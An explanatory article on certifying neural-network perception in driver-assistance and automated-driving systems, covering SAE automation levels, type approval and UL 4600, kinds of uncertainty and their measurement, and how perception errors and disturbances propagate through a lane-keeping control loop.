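# Uncertainty, disturbances and unpredictable neural networks in safety-critical driving

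## What it means to certify a learned part of a car

Driver-assistance and automated-driving systems use sensors, computers and software to do some or all of the driving. They range from systems that brake when a collision is close or steer the car back into its lane to systems that carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Many rely on deep neural networks, which are functions with many layers of adjustable numbers. Such a network might take a camera image as input and output the label "pedestrian" and a box around the pedestrian. Engineers call the network a learned component because they fit it to examples rather than writing it out as rules. The software is safety-critical because a wrong output can injure someone, so its maker normally has to vouch for its safety, often to an outside authority, before selling it. People disagree about what counts as good grounds for vouching for a neural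 network.

### From camera to brake

In automatic emergency braking, a camera, perhaps with a radar, records the road ahead. Perception software turns the recording into an estimate of the scene: a pedestrian 20 metres ahead, with the car closing at 10 metres per second. Planning software then picks an action. An engineer may only need to write a rule that divides the distance by the closing speed, which gives two seconds here, and orders braking when the result falls below some limit. Control software converts the order into brake pressure. Lane keeping follows the same steps, using an image to find the lane markings, then the car's offset from the centre, then a steering correction. As the car moves, the camera records a different picture and the cycle repeats, which engineers call a closed loop.

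Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues note in *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) that several simple assistance functions work without any artificial intelligence. They describe current automated-driving software as mostly modular, with separate pieces for perception, planning and other tasks that pass values across fixed interfaces, so that engineers can check or replace one piece without securing the whole system again. Developers began using neural networks in these pieces because they were more accurate than older methods. According to Zhu, Huang and colleagues in *Safety-Assured Design and Adaptation of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2021), networks are now widely used in perception and increasingly in planning and control. Some designs replace all the pieces with a single learned system, which, as Ullrich and colleagues point out, removes the intermediate points that an engineer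 could inspect.

In the braking example, the network would typically do only the perception step. If it outputs "empty road" when there is a pedestrian ahead, the car will hit the pedestrian even if the division and the rule after it are flawless.

### How engineers train a network

Each unit in a network multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The next layer of units does the same with the previous layer's outputs. The whole network is a function $f(x;\theta)$, where $x$ is the image and $\theta$ is the set of all the weights, often many millions.

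Training starts from weights that are more or less random and from a training set: images $x_i$, each with a correct answer $y_i$ that usually comes from a human labeller. A loss function $\ell$ measures how far an output is from the correct answer. The computer then looks for weights that make the average loss over the $n$ examples small:

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i;\theta),\,y_i\big)$$

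For each weight, the training algorithm works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, then shifts the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this a great many times with further examples. When the results are good enough, engineers typically freeze the weights and install the network in cars.

Someone reading the hand-written braking rule can find its limit of, say, two seconds and ask whether that is enough. A network has no such line to read, because whatever makes it output "pedestrian" is spread over the weights, few of which have a meaning that anyone can state. An engineer can print every weight and compute the output for any available image, but has no short description of the network's behaviour that also covers the images nobody has tried. Trying them all is infeasible, since even a greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels, far smaller than anything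 a car's camera records, has about $10^{1888}$ possible versions at 256 shades per pixel.

Developers check a network on a test set, labelled examples that they kept out of training. The error rate on the test set is a fair estimate of the error rate on new inputs if those inputs come from the same source in the same proportions. The estimate may not hold under distribution shift, when the inputs met in operation differ from those used in training or testing.

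Suppose a network misses the pedestrian in 1% of daytime images and in 20% of night images. On a test set with 2% night images, its error rate is about 1.4%. In a car that does half its driving after dark, the same network, with the same weights, has an error rate of 10.5%. If the test set contained no snow, the test result carries hardly any information about snow. Zhu and colleagues trace part of a network's uncertainty to such gaps, regions of the input domain with too little training data. They say this uncertainty is generally very difficult to bound because a car may meet so many scenarios.

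### Operating conditions and the fallback

Manufacturers can narrow the gap by limiting the conditions in which a function may run. The usual term for these conditions is the operational design domain, which the engineering association SAE International defines in its standard J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), as the conditions under which a driving function is specifically designed to work. The standard gives the example of a vehicle that drives only on one military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour. Such limits help only to the extent that they cover the conditions that affect the network's performance. A limit to "fair weather", for example, still allows a low sun over a wet road. Conditions can also change during a drive, as when lane lines disappear for a stretch.

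J3016 sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5 according to who does which part of the driving. The most important part for certification is the fallback, which is the response when the system fails or the car leaves its operational design domain. Whoever performs the fallback must either take over the driving or bring the car to a stable stop, which the standard calls a minimal risk condition.

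| Level | What the system does | What the human does | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and supervises throughout | The driver |
| 3 | Does all the driving within its domain | Need not supervise, but must respond to a request to take over | The person who receives the request |
| 4 | Does all the driving within its domain | Nothing; anyone on board can be a passenger | The system |

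At Level 3 the system must keep driving for at least several seconds after it issues the request to take over. Automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance fall outside this scheme because they intervene only momentarily and the levels cover sustained driving. The term "lane-keeping assistance" is used loosely, however. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) counts it as Level 1 because it uses the term for a function that holds the car in the centre of its lane.

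The levels describe how driving is divided between the person and the car, and a higher level is not necessarily harder to build or better. A Level 4 shuttle on a fenced track is easier to engineer than a Level 3 car that drives on open roads in bad weather. Kim and colleagues write that many people read the levels as a ranking, and they cite a finding that 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car before the first Level 3 model reached the European market. This belief is a problem at Level 2, where safety depends on drivers knowing that they are still driving.

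The automation level also determines how much evidence is needed about the network. SAE International states that a Level 2 feature cannot recognise or respond to some events, and makes the driver responsible for handling them. At Level 4, nobody in the car has that responsibility. For highly automated vehicles, Ullrich and colleagues see two options, either a learned component that never errs or a monitoring component that detects its errors and intervenes in time.

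### Three meanings of "certified"

People use the word for three different acts, and much confusion about learned components comes from sliding between them.

Type approval is a government decision that comes before sale. In the European Union, a national authority must examine and approve a type of vehicle before it may go on the road. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, issues about 50,000 type approvals a year for vehicles and parts, including driver-assistance systems. On 10 April 2026 it approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which heise online's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands* (2026) places at SAE Level 2. The approval applies only in the Netherlands. Extending it to the whole Union requires a vote by the member states, possibly on 15 December 2026, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (2026).

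In the United States, *49 USC 30115* requires the manufacturer to certify to the dealer at delivery that the vehicle complies with the applicable federal safety standards. The manufacturer may not issue the certificate if, exercising reasonable care, it has reason to know that the certificate is false or misleading in a material respect. NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, does not certify vehicles; the government checks them afterwards, when they are in use. The certificate covers only what the standards require, so if no standard sets a requirement for a neural network, a truthful certificate gives no assurance about that network.

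Independent assessment against a standard is a separate process and need not involve a government. A developer following UL 4600, a standard for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision, writes an assurance case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Vehicle Technology* lists self-assessment and independent assessment as the ways to validate conformance. An independent assessor may work for the same company as the developer and mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* by Philip Koopman, a principal contributor to the standard. The standard also sets no pass mark for safety and no acceptable level of risk, according to UL's *Intent and key principles*.

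### The argument that networks cannot pass

In 2020 and 2021 Qi Zhu, an engineer at Northwestern University, and his co-authors published three conference papers on why it is hard to assure the safety of systems of this kind. *Know the Unknowns*, which Zhu, Li and colleagues presented at the design-automation conference ICCAD in November 2020, groups the difficulties into three categories. Disturbances are unexpected interference from outside, component faults and malicious attacks. Inherent uncertainties include the variety of roads, weather and traffic, and randomness in the car's own hardware and software. Lack of understanding covers inaccurate physical models and unpredictable network outputs. The paper uses "uncertainty" for all three, a broader meaning than most other researchers give the word.

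Two months later, at ASP-DAC, Zhu and colleagues described where these problems arise in a driving system. The environment introduces uncertainty, as do the perception, planning and control algorithms. Sensors and actuators add noise, and the computers that run the algorithms and the radio links between vehicles add disturbance. Zhu and colleagues argued that engineers must trace an error from sensor to actuator, because a study that stops at the perception module does not show how the error affects the car.

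Wang, Huang and colleagues word the problem most sharply in the third paper, *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems* (DATE 2021). They attribute the absence of deterministic guarantees to changing environments and "the lack of methodologies for predicting neural network behavior". They define a system as safe if and only if its true state (position, speed and so on) stays inside a permitted region at every moment, $x(t)\in P(t)$ for all $t\ge 0$. Prediction matters under this definition because the controller has only the network's estimate of the true state. Without a bound on the estimate's error, no one can work out whether the car will stay inside the region, however good the controller is.

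*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) again lists the probabilistic behaviour of machine learning among the safety challenges, and describes the older automotive safety standards as insufficient for Levels 3 to 5 of driving automation.

Put as an argument about certification, the diagnosis runs like this:

1. The road presents situations that nobody listed in advance.
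2. Disturbances alter what the network receives.
3. Nobody can predict the network's output on such inputs.
4. Certification requires that prediction.
5. So nobody can certify the component by present means.

The step about certification does not come from Zhu. Wang and colleagues write about safety throughout, and they treat the missing predictions as a research problem that they have started to work on. Each of the four premises can be disputed.

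A manufacturer can answer the claim about unlisted situations by narrowing the operational design domain until the list is nearly complete, or by arguing that an unlisted situation can still resemble the training examples closely enough. For disturbances, the dispute is about how large their effect is. Dirt on a lens changes the image, but the change may be smaller than the variation already in the training set, or a radar may compensate for it.

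No one can forecast a neural network's exact output for every possible image, but a guaranteed range of outputs or a reliable failure rate might be enough to certify the network. Wang and colleagues computed guaranteed ranges, with every pixel free to change by up to 0.01, for networks that sort handwritten digits into odd and even and are much smaller than a car's perception network.

The most practical objection is to the premise about certification, because authorities already approve such systems. The Dutch authority, RDW, approved Tesla's system, which uses cameras and artificial intelligence (GB News, *Tesla's self-driving technology approved in Europe for first time*), without asking for a forecast of every output. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* (2026) describes more than 1,000 test runs of its own, over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads,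 data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe, and monthly reports from the manufacturer now that the system is in use. The quality of some of this evidence is disputed. Reuters reported that independent researchers consider the safety figures Tesla supplied misleading, and the responsible minister refused to reopen the approval, according to Gore-Langton (2026), in *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*. RDW replies that it validated how Tesla collected the data and did not rely on the manufacturer's information alone.

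A defender of the premise can accept all of this and answer that the authority approved a car with an attentive driver in it, not the network itself.

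## Kinds of uncertainty and how they are measured

Most researchers divide uncertainty according to what would reduce it, whereas Zhu and colleagues use the one word for all the difficulties they describe. A better camera reduces one kind and more labelled images reduce another, while reducing a third requires people to go out and look for situations that nobody has thought of.

### Chance, missing knowledge and missing categories

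Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world or in the sensor. A pedestrian at the kerb may step out or wait, and every camera image contains some noise. More training data would not remove either kind of randomness. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what a model has learned, which suitable data could reduce. For example, a network trained on few night images has epistemic uncertainty in its outputs at night.

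Safety engineers often add ontological uncertainty, which is ignorance that a relevant object or situation exists. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (Gansch and Adee, 2020) argues for this category using the example of an observer who believes a universe contains two planets. If the observer treats the planets as points when they are really lumpy, the predictions will be slightly off. This uncertainty is epistemic, and a better description of the lumps will reduce it. Not knowing that a third planet exists is ontological uncertainty, and more precise work on the first two will not help. Gansch and Adee acknowledge that the boundary between the two kinds is blurred, and suggest surprise as a rough test.

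They also give a driving example with invented numbers. Of the objects a car meets, 60% are cars, 30% are pedestrians and 10% are something the developers left out. The network outputs nothing for 4.5% of the cars and pedestrians and for 70% of the left-out objects. So when an object is present and the network outputs nothing, the object is one of the left-out kind more than 60% of the time. Further testing on cars and pedestrians would make the 4.5% estimate more precise, but to address the larger problem of left-out objects, someone would have to study the road again and extend the list of objects.

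In a harder scene, a person crosses the road at dusk carrying a large mirror that hides most of their body and reflects empty asphalt.

In fading light, a camera image is noisy, and the few pixels that show a person's legs would fit a pair of bollards about as well. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which a million more dusk images from the same camera would not remove. If the training set held few dusk images, there is also epistemic uncertainty, which those extra images would help reduce. A mirror that shows a different piece of road adds ontological uncertainty if nobody on the team considered such an object, because there is then no label, test or requirement for it.

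These labels can change. Once an engineer lists "large reflective objects", the team knows what is missing and can collect examples, so the gap has become epistemic. A thermal camera might show the legs clearly, so the noise was irreducible only for a team that had settled on an ordinary camera. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen concluded in 2009 that modellers in engineering choose the labels, and use them to show others which uncertainties they intend to reduce. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) cite this conclusion in *Position*, a paper about uncertainty in chatbots.

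### Measuring disagreement between models

The usual measure starts from entropy. Suppose a model gives the probability $p$ that a pedestrian is present. The entropy of that answer, in bits, is

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

It is 1 bit when $p=0.5$ and falls to zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. A single model's 0.5 could reflect an ambiguous image or a gap in its training, and the number alone does not distinguish them. Researchers therefore often obtain predictions from several models, for instance by training the same network repeatedly from different random starting weights. For $M$ models with outputs $p_1,\dots,p_M$ and average output $\bar p$, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give the standard decomposition, which for a yes-or-no question is

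$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m)}_{\text{average entropy}}+\underbrace{I}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

Researchers commonly interpret the average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty, because it is the uncertainty that would remain if one knew which model was right. They interpret the mutual information $I$ as epistemic uncertainty. $I$ equals the average divergence of the individual predictions from their mean, so it is zero when the models agree and grows as their predictions differ more.

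With two models, three cases show how the formula behaves:

| Outputs of the two models | Total entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 1 bit | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits |
| 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits | 0 |

When one model outputs 0.99 and the other 0.01, their average is 0.5, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit, just as when both output 0.5. But each model is nearly certain on its own, with an entropy of about 0.08 bits, and the remaining 0.92 bits come from their disagreement.

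A car should probably slow down in both of the 1-bit cases, but developers need to respond to them differently. If both models output 0.5, the ambiguity is in the image, and a second type of sensor or a closer view is more likely to resolve it than more images of the same type. If the models flatly contradict each other, they have learned different rules from the same data, and labelled images of such scenes would show which rule is wrong.

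The last row is the dangerous one because both models could output 0.01 when there is a person behind the mirror, and the results would be the same as for an empty road. Models trained on the same images and labels can share a mistake, and the formula cannot detect this because it uses only their outputs.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, show the effect on a problem with a known answer. They trained an ensemble of networks on data generated from a curve that oscillates rapidly on the left, with hardly any noise, and runs smoothly on the right, with a lot of noise. The training method favours smooth functions, so the networks all missed the oscillations in much the same way, and the epistemic estimate on the left came out low. Each network also estimated the noise from its own errors, so the missed oscillations raised the aleatoric estimate. A developer who trusted these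 estimates would wrongly conclude that the left side was noisy and that more data would not help.

Even when the networks in an ensemble don't share a mistake, their spread tends to be too small. Jiménez and colleagues compared ten networks trained on one dataset with 200 networks trained on 20 newly drawn datasets. The ten networks varied less because their differences reflected random starting weights but not random variation between datasets.

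Unfamiliar objects can also go undetected when they consist of familiar parts. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) trained models on chemical measurements of white wines and used the epistemic estimates to pick out red ones. The two methods that had estimated uncertainty best elsewhere in the study scored about 0.98 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The researchers then matched the wines so that the reds lay no further from the training data than the whites. The same two methods fell to about 0.54, although a classifier trained on both colours still reached 0.95. Wine measurements differ greatly from road scenes, but a mirror that reflects ordinary asphalt poses the same difficulty.

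Wimmer and colleagues make the more basic objection that mutual information measures conflict when it is supposed to measure ignorance. If an observer knows nothing about a scene and considers every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 equally plausible, all of their uncertainty is lack of knowledge, yet the formula assigns it 0.28 bits of epistemic and 0.72 bits of aleatoric uncertainty. An observer who has narrowed the possibilities to "certainly a pedestrian" and "certainly not" gets the maximum epistemic uncertainty, 1 bit, despite knowing more. Kirchhof and colleagues point out that one school of researchers considers this second state the height of epistemic uncertainty, while another considers it close to the minimum because only two candidates are left.

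### Four ways of dealing with uncertainty

Measurement does not capture all of the uncertainty, so engineers also need other methods. Gansch and Adee sort the options into prevention, removal, tolerance and forecasting, adapting an older classification of ways to handle computer faults.

- **Prevention** keeps the uncertainty from arising. A shuttle operator that runs only in daylight on a closed route avoids the dusk scene altogether. Simple designs with well-understood parts also count.
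- **Removal** finds the uncertainty and reduces it, either during development or after release. If cars in service send back recordings of an object that the network missed, the developers can add it to the training set and the tests.
- **Tolerance** accepts that uncertainty remains and limits its effect. Sensors with overlapping fields of view are one example. A network that outputs an epistemic estimate, which the planner uses to slow the car, is another.
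- **Forecasting** estimates how much uncertainty is left, so that a company can decide whether to release the product. A test team might record how often it still meets types of object that are missing from its list.

Gansch and Adee would start with prevention, because whatever it eliminates needs no further treatment. But they do not expect prevention and removal to suffice on open roads. They also doubt that tolerance does much against ontological uncertainty, since designers can build in responses only to what they know about. For that kind of uncertainty, they prefer removal during use. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025), a paper on the safety of automated driving, likewise concludes that careful field monitoring is needed because roads are an open environment. This is sensible, but developers can discover a missing category this way only when a car encounters it, and the taxonomy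 leaves out the risk to people near the car at that moment.

Fault tolerance based on an uncertainty estimate also requires more than adding an output to the network. In *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, Aravantinos and Schlicht compare such an estimate with the diagnostic checks that engineers use for random hardware faults. They argue that the comparison is fair even though a network is software and always gives the same output for the same image. If a pedestrian shifts slightly in the image, the output may change, which in practice looks much like a random failure.

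Under this comparison, engineers must first list the faults that matter, in terms as specific as "pedestrian mistaken for a car", then detect them and define a reaction. A fault is either present or absent, so the continuous uncertainty estimate is useful only for deciding which. Even if the estimate is described as "epistemic", someone must still measure what share of the faults the detector catches, which the automotive standard ISO 26262 calls diagnostic coverage.

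### Can the two parts be separated?

Between 2024 and 2026, several groups questioned whether the aleatoric and epistemic estimates measure different things. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested nineteen methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and on a smaller image set. For the twelve methods that allow the entropy decomposition, they ranked the images by each estimate and compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 would mean identical orderings, and 0 would mean no relation. On ImageNet the correlations ran from 0.78 to 0.99, so the two estimates put the images in much the same order.

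Some of that overlap is real, because ambiguous photographs are also rarer in ImageNet's training set, so a model should have more of both kinds of uncertainty about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this unavoidable correlation is at most 0.45, well below what they observed. One pair of estimates had a correlation of only 0.15. It combined an ordinary network's score with a separate detector that measures how far an image lies from the training data. They regard such combinations as promising, but the detector had been tuned to one severity of image corruption, and its advantage disappeared at the next severity up.

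*Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) reports that two common methods for splitting uncertainty into its parts fail to separate them. It warns against using the split in high-stakes settings without first evaluating it thoroughly there.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues that the problem lies in the concepts of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty themselves. Researchers use the two terms for many different quantities, including noise in the data, the spread of a model's predictions and the accuracy of those predictions. Developers usually want to know how much uncertainty would remain after unlimited further data. The average entropy of current models' predictions is only an estimate of this, and it can be very inaccurate.

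Bickford Smith and colleagues instead base their measure on the decision. They assign a loss to each outcome, find the action with the smallest expected loss and use that loss as the measure of uncertainty. The reducible part is the expected decrease in that loss from new data. Suppose that driving into a pedestrian has a loss of 1,000 and braking for nothing has a loss of 1. If the probability $p$ that a pedestrian is ahead is 0.5, the best action is to brake, with an expected loss of 0.5. At $p=0.01$, braking is still best, with an expected loss of 0.99 compared with 10 for driving on. Entropy is much higher in the first case, but the decision-based measure is higher in the second. Agreeing on the losses is the hard part, and Bickford Smith and colleagues acknowledge that losses can be difficult to specify.

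In the most recent reply, Wizgall and colleagues, who include Mucsányi, partly defend the existing methods. They took the inputs of 13 real datasets and generated the outcomes themselves so that they could calculate the true uncertainties. The true aleatoric and epistemic values had an average correlation of 0.42, and most methods' estimates were only slightly more correlated. This makes the problem look milder than it did in 2024.

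This result depends on defining epistemic uncertainty as the spread of the functions that remain plausible given the data. If the definition also includes the deployed model's own systematic error, which a safety engineer would care about, the excess correlation grows for every method listed. The experiments predicted a quantity from tables of numbers, whereas Mucsányi and colleagues classified photographs, so the newer figures do not overturn the older ones for camera images.

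Kirchhof and colleagues criticize the division of uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic, but they would keep the two terms for work such as choosing which data to label next, provided that authors state exactly what they mean. This seems right for driving too, where strong disagreement between models is a good reason to collect more images of a scene. However, models that mostly agree may still be wrong, and Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating any epistemic estimate in a safety-critical application as a lower bound.

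### Doubt about the safety argument

All the quantities so far concern the road, the sensors or the network. A safety engineer also worries about whether the evidence supports the claim that the system is safe. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, call this assurance uncertainty and define it as a lack of knowledge, and so of confidence, about whether a safety argument is complete and valid.

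Uncertainty about a safety claim can be large even when the network's own uncertainty is small. A developer might claim that a network detects 99% of pedestrians at dusk, and offer a test result as evidence. Burton and Herd draw on earlier work that locates the possible weaknesses in the context, the evidence and the inference. The context may be wrong if the test defines dusk by the clock, because a wooded street gets dark earlier. The evidence may be flawed if labellers overlooked the same half-hidden people that the network missed. The inference may fail because the misses may occur in consecutive images. A 99% detection rate per image is therefore weak evidence of how often the network loses a pedestrian for a full second. Agreement among several models would not expose any of these faults.

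Some researchers try to put numbers on this doubt. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, divide confidence in a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With $r$ successes and $s$ failures, the three shares are

$$b=\frac{r}{r+s+2},\qquad d=\frac{s}{r+s+2},\qquad u=\frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

Their example is a traffic cone detector that found 2,334 cones in testing and missed 106, a detection rate of 95.66%. The formulas give a belief of 0.9558, a disbelief of 0.0434 and an uncertainty of 0.0008. The uncertainty is so small because it depends only on the number of observations. It would be the same if all 2,440 cones had stood on one sunny stretch of motorway. Herd and Heinemann therefore add uncertainty by hand to allow for doubts about the quality of the dataset. How much to add is a matter of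 judgement, and Burton and Herd criticise numerical confidence scores in general for the same reliance on judgement.

The method also updates the confidence while the system is running. In a simulated construction zone, a monitor compares the detector's output with the actual cones and records a violation when the detector misses too large a share of them. Violations convert belief in the safety claim directly into disbelief. This differs by design from ordinary statistical updating, in which one more miss added to those 2,440 observations would lower the belief by less than 0.001.

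## Disturbances and how they pass through the control loop

When a gust of wind pushes a car sideways, the push is a disturbance. Uncertainty is what the developer does not know about it, such as how hard the next gust will blow. A gust would still push the car even if the developer knew everything about gusts. IFAC's *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, a glossary from the international federation of control engineers, defines a disturbance as "an unknown (and uncontrolled) input acting on a system". The same glossary defines a fault as an unpermitted deviation in some property of the system itself, such as a cracked camera lens.

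### A gust, worn paint, a lost frame and a late answer

A gust of wind on a straight road fits the definition of a disturbance exactly, because it adds a force that nobody commanded and leaves every part of the car working. A worn road marking fits less neatly, because it also leaves the car working but acts on the camera image instead of the wheels. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) models perception in a lane-following car as a function of both the vehicle's state and its environment, so a car at the same position can get a different estimate after a road crew repaints the line.

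A dropped camera frame is a brief fault that leaves the controller with an old image. A computation can also finish late without any fault, for example because the processor was busy with other tasks. The controller then receives an answer that was correct for an earlier moment.

Zhu and colleagues use "disturbance" in a wide sense that includes the dropped frame, which a strict reading of the glossary would exclude. The wider sense is more practical for a car that depends on a camera and a computer, so from here on a disturbance is any unwanted influence on the vehicle, its sensors or its computation during operation.

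An attack, unlike a gust, is deliberate. Wang and colleagues cite researchers who showed that a specially designed patch on the road can lead a car out of its lane. An engineer can estimate from weather records how often strong gusts occur, but an attacker can choose the most harmful patch and use it every day. Model error is the difference between the engineer's equations and the real car. It can arise because the tyres have worn or the boot is full, and it can last the whole drive.

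### From one step to the next

To work out what such events do to a car, engineers write an equation that gives the state at the next time step from the state at this one. In the version that Wang and colleagues use, the controller multiplies the estimated state by a fixed matrix $K$ to get its command. Let $x_k$ be the true state at step $k$, $e_k$ the state estimation error (true state minus estimated state) and $w_k$ the external disturbance. The estimate is then $x_k-e_k$, the command is $K(x_k-e_k)$, and the next state is

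$$x_{k+1}=(A+BK)\,x_k-BK\,e_k+E\,w_k$$

Here $A$ describes how the state would change without a command, $B$ the effect of a command, and $E$ the effect of the disturbance. The gust enters through $w_k$, where Wang and colleagues also put model error, and the worn marking enters through $e_k$. The same matrix $K$ multiplies the true state and the error, so the controller responds to a perception error as strongly as to a real change of position.

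Nobody knows $e_k$ and $w_k$ in advance, but an engineer may know limits for them. Suppose each component of the error stays between $-\eta$ and $\eta$, and the disturbance stays in some set $W$. If $X_k$ is the set of all states the car could be in at step $k$, then

$$X_{k+1}=(A+BK)\,X_k\;\oplus\;(-BK)[-\eta,\eta]\;\oplus\;E\,W$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means adding every member of one set to every member of the other. The calculation starts with every state the car could be in now, moves each one as the controlled car would move, then widens the result by every shift that an allowed error or disturbance could cause. Repeating this for each step gives the reachable set. If that set contains no forbidden state, such as a wheel over the line, the car is safe for that many steps as long as errors and disturbances stay within their limits. This holds whether the disturbances come from the weather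 or an attacker.

Exact reachable sets get more complicated with every step, so programs usually replace them with simpler shapes that enclose them. A "safe" verdict remains reliable, but a failure to verify does not prove danger, because the forbidden state may lie only in the extra space the simpler shape adds. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) notes that this extra space can make an analysis too conservative to certify a system.

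### A lane-keeping example

Let $x_k$ now be a single number, the car's offset from the lane centre in metres, and let the controller correct a tenth of the offset that perception reports. Take a step to be half a second. The equation becomes

$$x_{k+1}=0.9\,x_k+0.1\,e_k+w_k$$

Suppose perception is never wrong by more than 0.2 m, and wind and road slope never shift the car by more than 0.02 m in a step. If the offset is at most $r_k$ now, it is at most $r_{k+1}=0.9\,r_k+0.04$ at the next step. Starting from the centre, this limit grows to 0.04 m, then 0.076 m, but it never passes 0.4 m, because $0.9\times0.4+0.04=0.4$. A 1.9 m wide car centred in a 3.5 m wide lane has 0.8 m to spare on each side, so it never leaves the lane, even if every error and gust pushes it the same way.

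Now let the paint wear off, and let the network take a seam in the asphalt for the lane line. The estimate is wrong by 3 m and stays wrong by 3 m. With no wind at all, a centred car moves as follows:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | 0.30 m | 0.57 m | 0.81 m | 1.03 m | 1.23 m |

The car is over the line at the third step and 0.43 m beyond it at the fifth. The controller works correctly throughout, but it uses the wrong lane centre.

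Stronger steering does not solve this. If the controller corrects a share $g$ of the reported offset instead of a tenth, the long-run limit on the offset is $\eta+w_{\max}/g$, where $w_{\max}$ is the largest disturbance per step. Raising $g$ from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the wind's contribution from 0.2 m to 0.04 m but leaves the perception error's contribution at 0.2 m. The stuck 3 m error would then move the car 1.5 m in a single step. This is an old trade-off in control engineering. The textbook chapter *Controller Design* explains that feedback can reduce the effect of disturbances on the process but also carries measurement noise back into it, which Åström (2019), in *Feedback Fundamentals*, lists among the bad properties of feedback.

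How long a perception error lasts matters as much as its size. If errors varied independently from step to step with a standard deviation of 0.2 m, they would mostly cancel, and the car's resulting offset would have a standard deviation of about 0.05 m. A constant error of 0.2 m eventually shifts the car by the full 0.2 m. Two networks with the same average error size can therefore push the car off course by very different amounts.

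Robust control, the branch of control theory that designs for every disturbance within stated limits, can turn all this into a requirement. In the example, the car always stays in its lane if the perception error never exceeds 0.6 m. But nobody has such a limit for a camera network on an open road. Wang and colleagues assume that the network is perfectly accurate on a clean image, so all its error comes from a bounded change to the image. The seam in the asphalt violates that assumption, because the network is wrong on a clean image. They write that their approach extends to this kind of error if someone can bound it, but that deriving such a bound is in general very challenging.

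The error also changes with the situation. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, give the example of camera images that blur at high speed. They also note that errors at successive moments depend on one another, which rules out the simplest statistical methods. They use recorded runs to estimate error limits that hold with a chosen probability, rather than assuming a worst case. They set separate limits for each region of the state space and use them to calculate the reachable sets. In tests on a toy hill-climbing problem and a tenth-scale racing car, these sets were significantly smaller than those from an earlier method that varied the limits with time. The probability applies only to new runs that resemble the recorded ones.

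### The motor experiment

Wang and colleagues tried the set calculation on an electric motor, which is simpler than a car but obeys an equation of the same form. The motor's state consists of its shaft speed and current, which each had to stay between −0.5 and 0.5. The controller acted every 20 milliseconds. The estimation error and the disturbance could each be as large as 0.05. At the start, the speed and current were both estimated at 0.45, close to the upper limit.

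Wang and colleagues compared four controllers that were all stable, meaning that the motor would settle if left undisturbed. The calculation verified three of them as safe over the next 15 steps but could not verify the fourth. They then kept one of the verified controllers and varied the error limit from 0.02 to 0.15. The calculation could guarantee safety for limits up to 0.05 but not from 0.1 upwards. They suggest that an engineer could use such an analysis to choose a perception network.

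The 0.05 threshold, however, is specific to that controller and its starting state. With an estimate of 0.45 and an error of up to 0.1, the true value could already be 0.55 at the start, outside the permitted range before the controller acts. Under the published equations, if the motor starts at an estimated zero, both quantities stay below 0.25 even with errors of 0.15. Similarly, a perception network that is accurate enough in the middle of the lane may not be near its edge.

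The motor also had no perception network. Wang and colleagues assumed the error limits for the motor and computed real ones only in their separate study of handwritten digits. They say they separated the two because they lacked suitable examples and the work required heavy computation.

### When the answer comes late

The same equation can include a missing frame as an extra estimation error, equal to the distance the car has moved since the last good frame. In the lane-keeping example, that distance is at most 0.08 m as long as the car is within its 0.4 m band, so one lost frame has little effect. Distances along the road are larger, since a car at 108 km/h covers 3 m in a tenth of a second.

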